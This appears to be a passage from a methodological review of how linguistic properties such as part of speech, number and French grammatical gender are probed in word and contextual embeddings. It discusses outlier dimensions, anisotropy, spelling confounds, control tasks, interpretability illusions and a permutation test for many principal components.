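Articles are harder to match because no French noun is as common as "la", so the only fair comparison is with other very common words, such as "de" and "et" (and). Matching for frequency matters because some columns can favor common words, as Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) show in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They searched the last layer of eight language models for columns with extreme values on most inputs, and found between 4 and 38 per model, out of several thousand. When they set all the other columns to zero, Pythia-12B predicted "the" in 15,272 of 50,000 contexts and "a" in 5,015. When they set only the extreme columns to zero, the model predicted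 a wider range of words and its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. Four other models behaved similarly and three did not.

Several of these columns also correlate with word frequency in the models' output tables. In the first direction of GPT-OSS-120B's output table, Miyashita found "the" and "a" next to punctuation, "and" and "to". The correlation with frequency suggests that these may be together because they are the most common pieces in the vocabulary, rather than because they are function words.

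Mu and Viswanath's remedy is to subtract the mean and delete the first few components, about one for every hundred columns. Similarities between the resulting vectors agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons, with an average improvement of 1.7 points over all 14. Scores on grammatical analogies rose by only 0.2 points, but since they didn't fall, the deleted components can't have contained much that was useful for those analogies. The remedy would be a bad one for a table like that of Musil's recurrent encoder, where the first component separates verbs from nouns, because deleting that component would remove information about part of speech along with any effect of frequency.

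### A few columns with extreme values

Contextual embeddings have a related problem. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. This average would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Vectors that cluster in some directions like this are called *anisotropic*. In a layer where two random words have a cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of "table" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random words before interpreting any similarity.

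Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a handful of columns. A cosine is a sum with one term per column,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so they could calculate how much each column contributes to the average. They then deleted the largest contributor and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones:

| Vectors | Share of the average cosine from one column | Variance in the old cosines that the new ones explain |
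|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 3% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 11% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 56.6% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 4.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 12.4% |

In BERT's layer 11, one of the 768 dimensions largely determines which words look similar. Static embeddings and the input embedding tables of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet hardly have this problem.

A column can dominate cosines because its mean is far from zero or because its values vary a lot. Only the variation affects PCA, because PCA subtracts the mean. Suppose an embedding has 768 uncorrelated columns, one with a standard deviation of 30 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. The first component is the high-variance column, and it accounts for $900/(900+767)$, or 54%, of the variance. If each column is divided by its standard deviation, every column accounts for 0.13%.

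Timkey and van Schijndel compared these corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings. Subtracting the mean helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few columns still varied enormously. Subtracting the mean and rescaling the columns helped in almost every layer. The column with the most variance often marked full stops or the first position in the text, so a separate cluster on a plot of contextual embeddings may contain only punctuation.

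Frequency can also show up in the leading components of contextual embeddings. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found that common and rare words were separated on the first two components of BERT and XLNet embeddings, but could not establish this for GPT-2 or ELECTRA, whose word embeddings formed dense clumps.

*Une étude statistique des plongements dans les modèles transformers pour le français* (Fosse, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the vectors within a sentence vary in FlauBERT and CamemBERT, the two French models that appear most often in this field. The models have similar designs and 768 columns each, but in the last layer the variance shot up in FlauBERT, after growing slowly through the earlier layers, and dropped sharply in CamemBERT. The same ten or so columns caused the increase in FlauBERT in every sentence.

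An unscaled PCA of FlauBERT's last layer would mostly plot those columns. They could also dominate the median rule that Goliakova and Langlois applied to that layer, because the rule adds up distances over columns without rescaling them. This may be one reason why logistic regression recovered more. Fosse and colleagues could not explain this difference between the two models. They estimated that the last layer effectively uses 522 dimensions in FlauBERT and 430 in CamemBERT, so a two-dimensional plot of either layer omits a great deal, with or without rescaling.

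A column with high variance may or may not matter to the model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that deleting the dominant columns barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, whereas Macocco and colleagues found large losses in most of the newer models. The two studies selected columns by different criteria, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

### Endings and word pieces

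Embedding methods that use letters or word pieces can infer a noun's gender from its ending, and number is even easier to confuse with spelling. Suppose a model splits "tables" into "table" and "s", and a researcher represents the word by the average of the two vectors, $(v_{\text{table}}+v_{\text{s}})/2$. The vector for every regular plural split this way then includes $v_{\text{s}}/2$. A linear classifier could detect plurals from this shared term alone, and would do well even if the vectors for all the pieces were random.

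Using only single-piece words avoids this problem, but the row for a whole word can also reflect its spelling. Liu and Han found that the strongest components of "king" and "queen" in Qwen's input table include ones for the letters K and Q.

ELMo computes its lowest vectors from a word's letters, and the errors of classifiers trained on ELMo suggest that spelling matters. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained such classifiers to label parts of speech, with separate labels for singular and plural names. A classifier with a hidden layer often chose the plural label for words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." and for the company name "Dataproducts", which the data label as singular. A linear classifier made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect the hidden layer combines a sign of plurality with a sign of being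 a name. The sign of plurality could be the final *-s*, although "systems" is also an ordinary plural.

Even when all forms of a noun are held out together, the classifier may still benefit from spelling, because other nouns in the training set may share its ending. A stricter test also holds out all nouns with the same ending. If every noun in *-age* is in the test set, the classifier can't have learned from other nouns that this ending is usually masculine.

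Exceptions are even more informative. "Fromage" (cheese) and "voyage" (journey) are masculine, like most nouns in *-age*, but "plage" (beach) and "cage" are feminine. A classifier trained on the regular nouns that still labels "plage" as feminine must be using something besides the ending. For English number, singular nouns that end in *-s*, such as "lens" and "bus", and plurals that don't, such as "children" and "mice", can serve the same purpose.

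### Ambiguous words that studies leave out

Musil discarded forms with more than one part of speech, about one form in eight. Goliakova and Langlois made a similar selection for French. This filtering gives every remaining word a clear label, but also removes the words most likely to lie between the categories.

With vectors of word counts, a word that is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb lies between the two groups because its vector averages over its uses. If nouns lie at 3 along some component and verbs at −3, a word that is a noun in half of its uses and behaves like a typical noun or verb each time lies at 0. One that is a noun three quarters of the time lies at 1.5. Deleting such words therefore empties the space between the two groups. In the Swedish gender study, which kept them, 100 of the network's 171 errors were nouns that also belong to another part of speech.

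A classifier may still be able to handle ambiguous words correctly. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze tested this with another artificial language, in which 50 words occur only in one kind of context, 45 only in a second kind, and five in both. They trained a linear support vector machine on the unambiguous words to decide whether a word can occur in the second kind of context, as all five ambiguous words can.

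When the ambiguous words were used equally often in both ways, the classifier was almost always right with all six embedding methods. With vectors of weighted counts, it got every ambiguous word wrong when the less common use made up about 35% of occurrences or less. With word2vec's skip-gram method, it was still close to 100% accurate at 25%. A static embedding can therefore encode a word's less common use even when a plot would show the word among those with the more common use.

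Researchers could keep ambiguous words and test for each category separately. For "ferme", which can be a noun, an adjective or a verb, all three labels would be correct. Reporting the results with and without these words would show how much of the separation depends on leaving them out. Researchers could also report what share of running text the omitted words make up, because a few very common forms, such as French "la" and "le", can account for a large part of a text.

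### Classifiers that memorise words

A classifier tested on running text, like the one for Llama's input embeddings, can score well by memorising the usual category of each common word. Hewitt and Liang designed the *control task* to measure such memorisation. They randomly assigned each word in an English corpus one of 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label for every occurrence of the word. Because the labels are random, a classifier can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

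*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones:

| Vectors | Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
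| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The classifier with a large hidden layer is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real labels, but it memorises far more. The last row comes from a network with random weights that received ELMo's letter-based word vectors as input. This network had learned nothing about context, yet a linear classifier scored within a point of what it scored on the trained layers. An accuracy of 97% on running text is therefore weak evidence that a model infers parts of speech from context.

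Selectivity also changes the comparison between ELMo's layers. Layer 1 has the higher accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because words are easier to identify from that layer's vectors.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because they give "love" the same label everywhere, while in real English it can be a noun or a verb. The random task therefore rewards pure memorization in a way that the real one does not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always comes from the classifier alone. Its method scored 74.5% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real labels, even though other tests in the paper indicated that the method had little capacity to learn the task by itself.

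*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Memorised labels take many more bits than regular ones, and researchers don't have to choose the classifier's size to maximise selectivity. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

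For a static table, holding out whole words already prevents this kind of memorising, though a classifier can still exploit shared endings and frequency.

Comparing a model with randomised copies of itself tests what training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports this comparison for parts of speech in BERT, using 100 randomised copies. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

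### Convincing examples

People often name a component after the words that score highest on it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how unreliable this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, took one vector per sentence from the last layer, and looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in a given coordinate.

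The sentences with the highest values in column 221 were about the meaning of songs when they came from Quora questions. In Wikipedia passages, the highest-scoring sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators then looked for patterns without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from columns, but also in 82% of the sets from random directions. For sentences drawn at random, the figure was 14%. A column had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

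This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ones furthest out in *any* direction tend to resemble each other. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region, so the highest-ranked group differs between sources. The study did not examine tables of word embeddings, but these also place similar words together, so a list of the top 20 words on a component could mislead in the same way. Lists from random directions would provide a baseline, and repeating the analysis on a second vocabulary would show whether the pattern holds. Correlations over all the words, like Musil's, are much less prone to this problem.

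A few leading components can also explain a model's behaviour on familiar data without explaining how it works in general. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket. Attention in the second layer uses certain vectors to find the bracket that is still open. The researchers reduced these vectors to their four leading dimensions, and the model made nearly the same predictions as before on arrangements of brackets from training. On new arrangements, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. They found similar gaps when models trained on Java code had to complete code in other programming languages.

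*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network, simpler than a language model, that had learned one easy property and one hard one. With only two principal components kept, it still identified the easy property perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components for any improvement. If part of speech is easy and gender hard, a plot of two components could similarly mislead by showing part of speech and missing gender. Checking this in a language model would mean keeping only the leading components and testing agreement on unusual nouns and long sentences as well as on phrases like "la table ronde".

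Interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a vector along a chosen direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that this definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that most people would accept, and that the reported cases result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. The concern seems justified at least sometimes, because the plural feature in Pythia's fifth layer promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov turned it up but followed the wrong noun in normal use.

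### A permutation test for many components

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that some principal components of a BERT model with only random weights correlated "significantly" with whether film reviews were positive or negative. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

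The same thing can happen to anyone who goes through 300 components looking for one that goes with verbs. If none of them does, about 15 will still pass a test at the 5% level. A permutation test can correct for this:

1. Run PCA once and compute the correlation $r_k$ between the label "verb" and the scores on each component $k$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the words, which keeps the number of verbs the same, and compute all the correlations again.
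3. Write down only the largest of them, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say $B=999$.

The corrected p-value of component $k$ is

$$p_k=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles whose largest correlation is at least }|r_k|}{B+1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this formula for a single statistic. Using the largest correlation from each shuffle extends it to all 300 components, because each component's correlation is then compared with the largest ones that chance produces across all the components. If the researcher also tries several categories, the largest value should be taken across those too. The PCA doesn't use the labels, so the researcher doesn't need to repeat it for each shuffle.

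With 1,000 words, a single correlation is significant at the 5% level if it is above about 0.06. Correcting for 300 components raises this threshold to about 0.12. With 20,000 words, the corrected threshold falls to about 0.027, and even the correlation of 0.068 in Musil's sentiment model would pass easily. The size of a correlation therefore matters as well as its p-value.

The same test can address some of the other explanations if the labels are shuffled differently. For gender, "chat" and "chats" should always receive the same label, since they are not independent evidence. Shuffling only among words of similar frequency tests whether verbs differ from equally common nouns, and shuffling among nouns with the same ending tests whether gender explains anything that spelling doesn't. For articles, shuffling by frequency can only swap the labels of "la" and "le" with those of words such as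 "de" and "et", so it tests whether articles differ from other very common words, not whether they differ from nouns.
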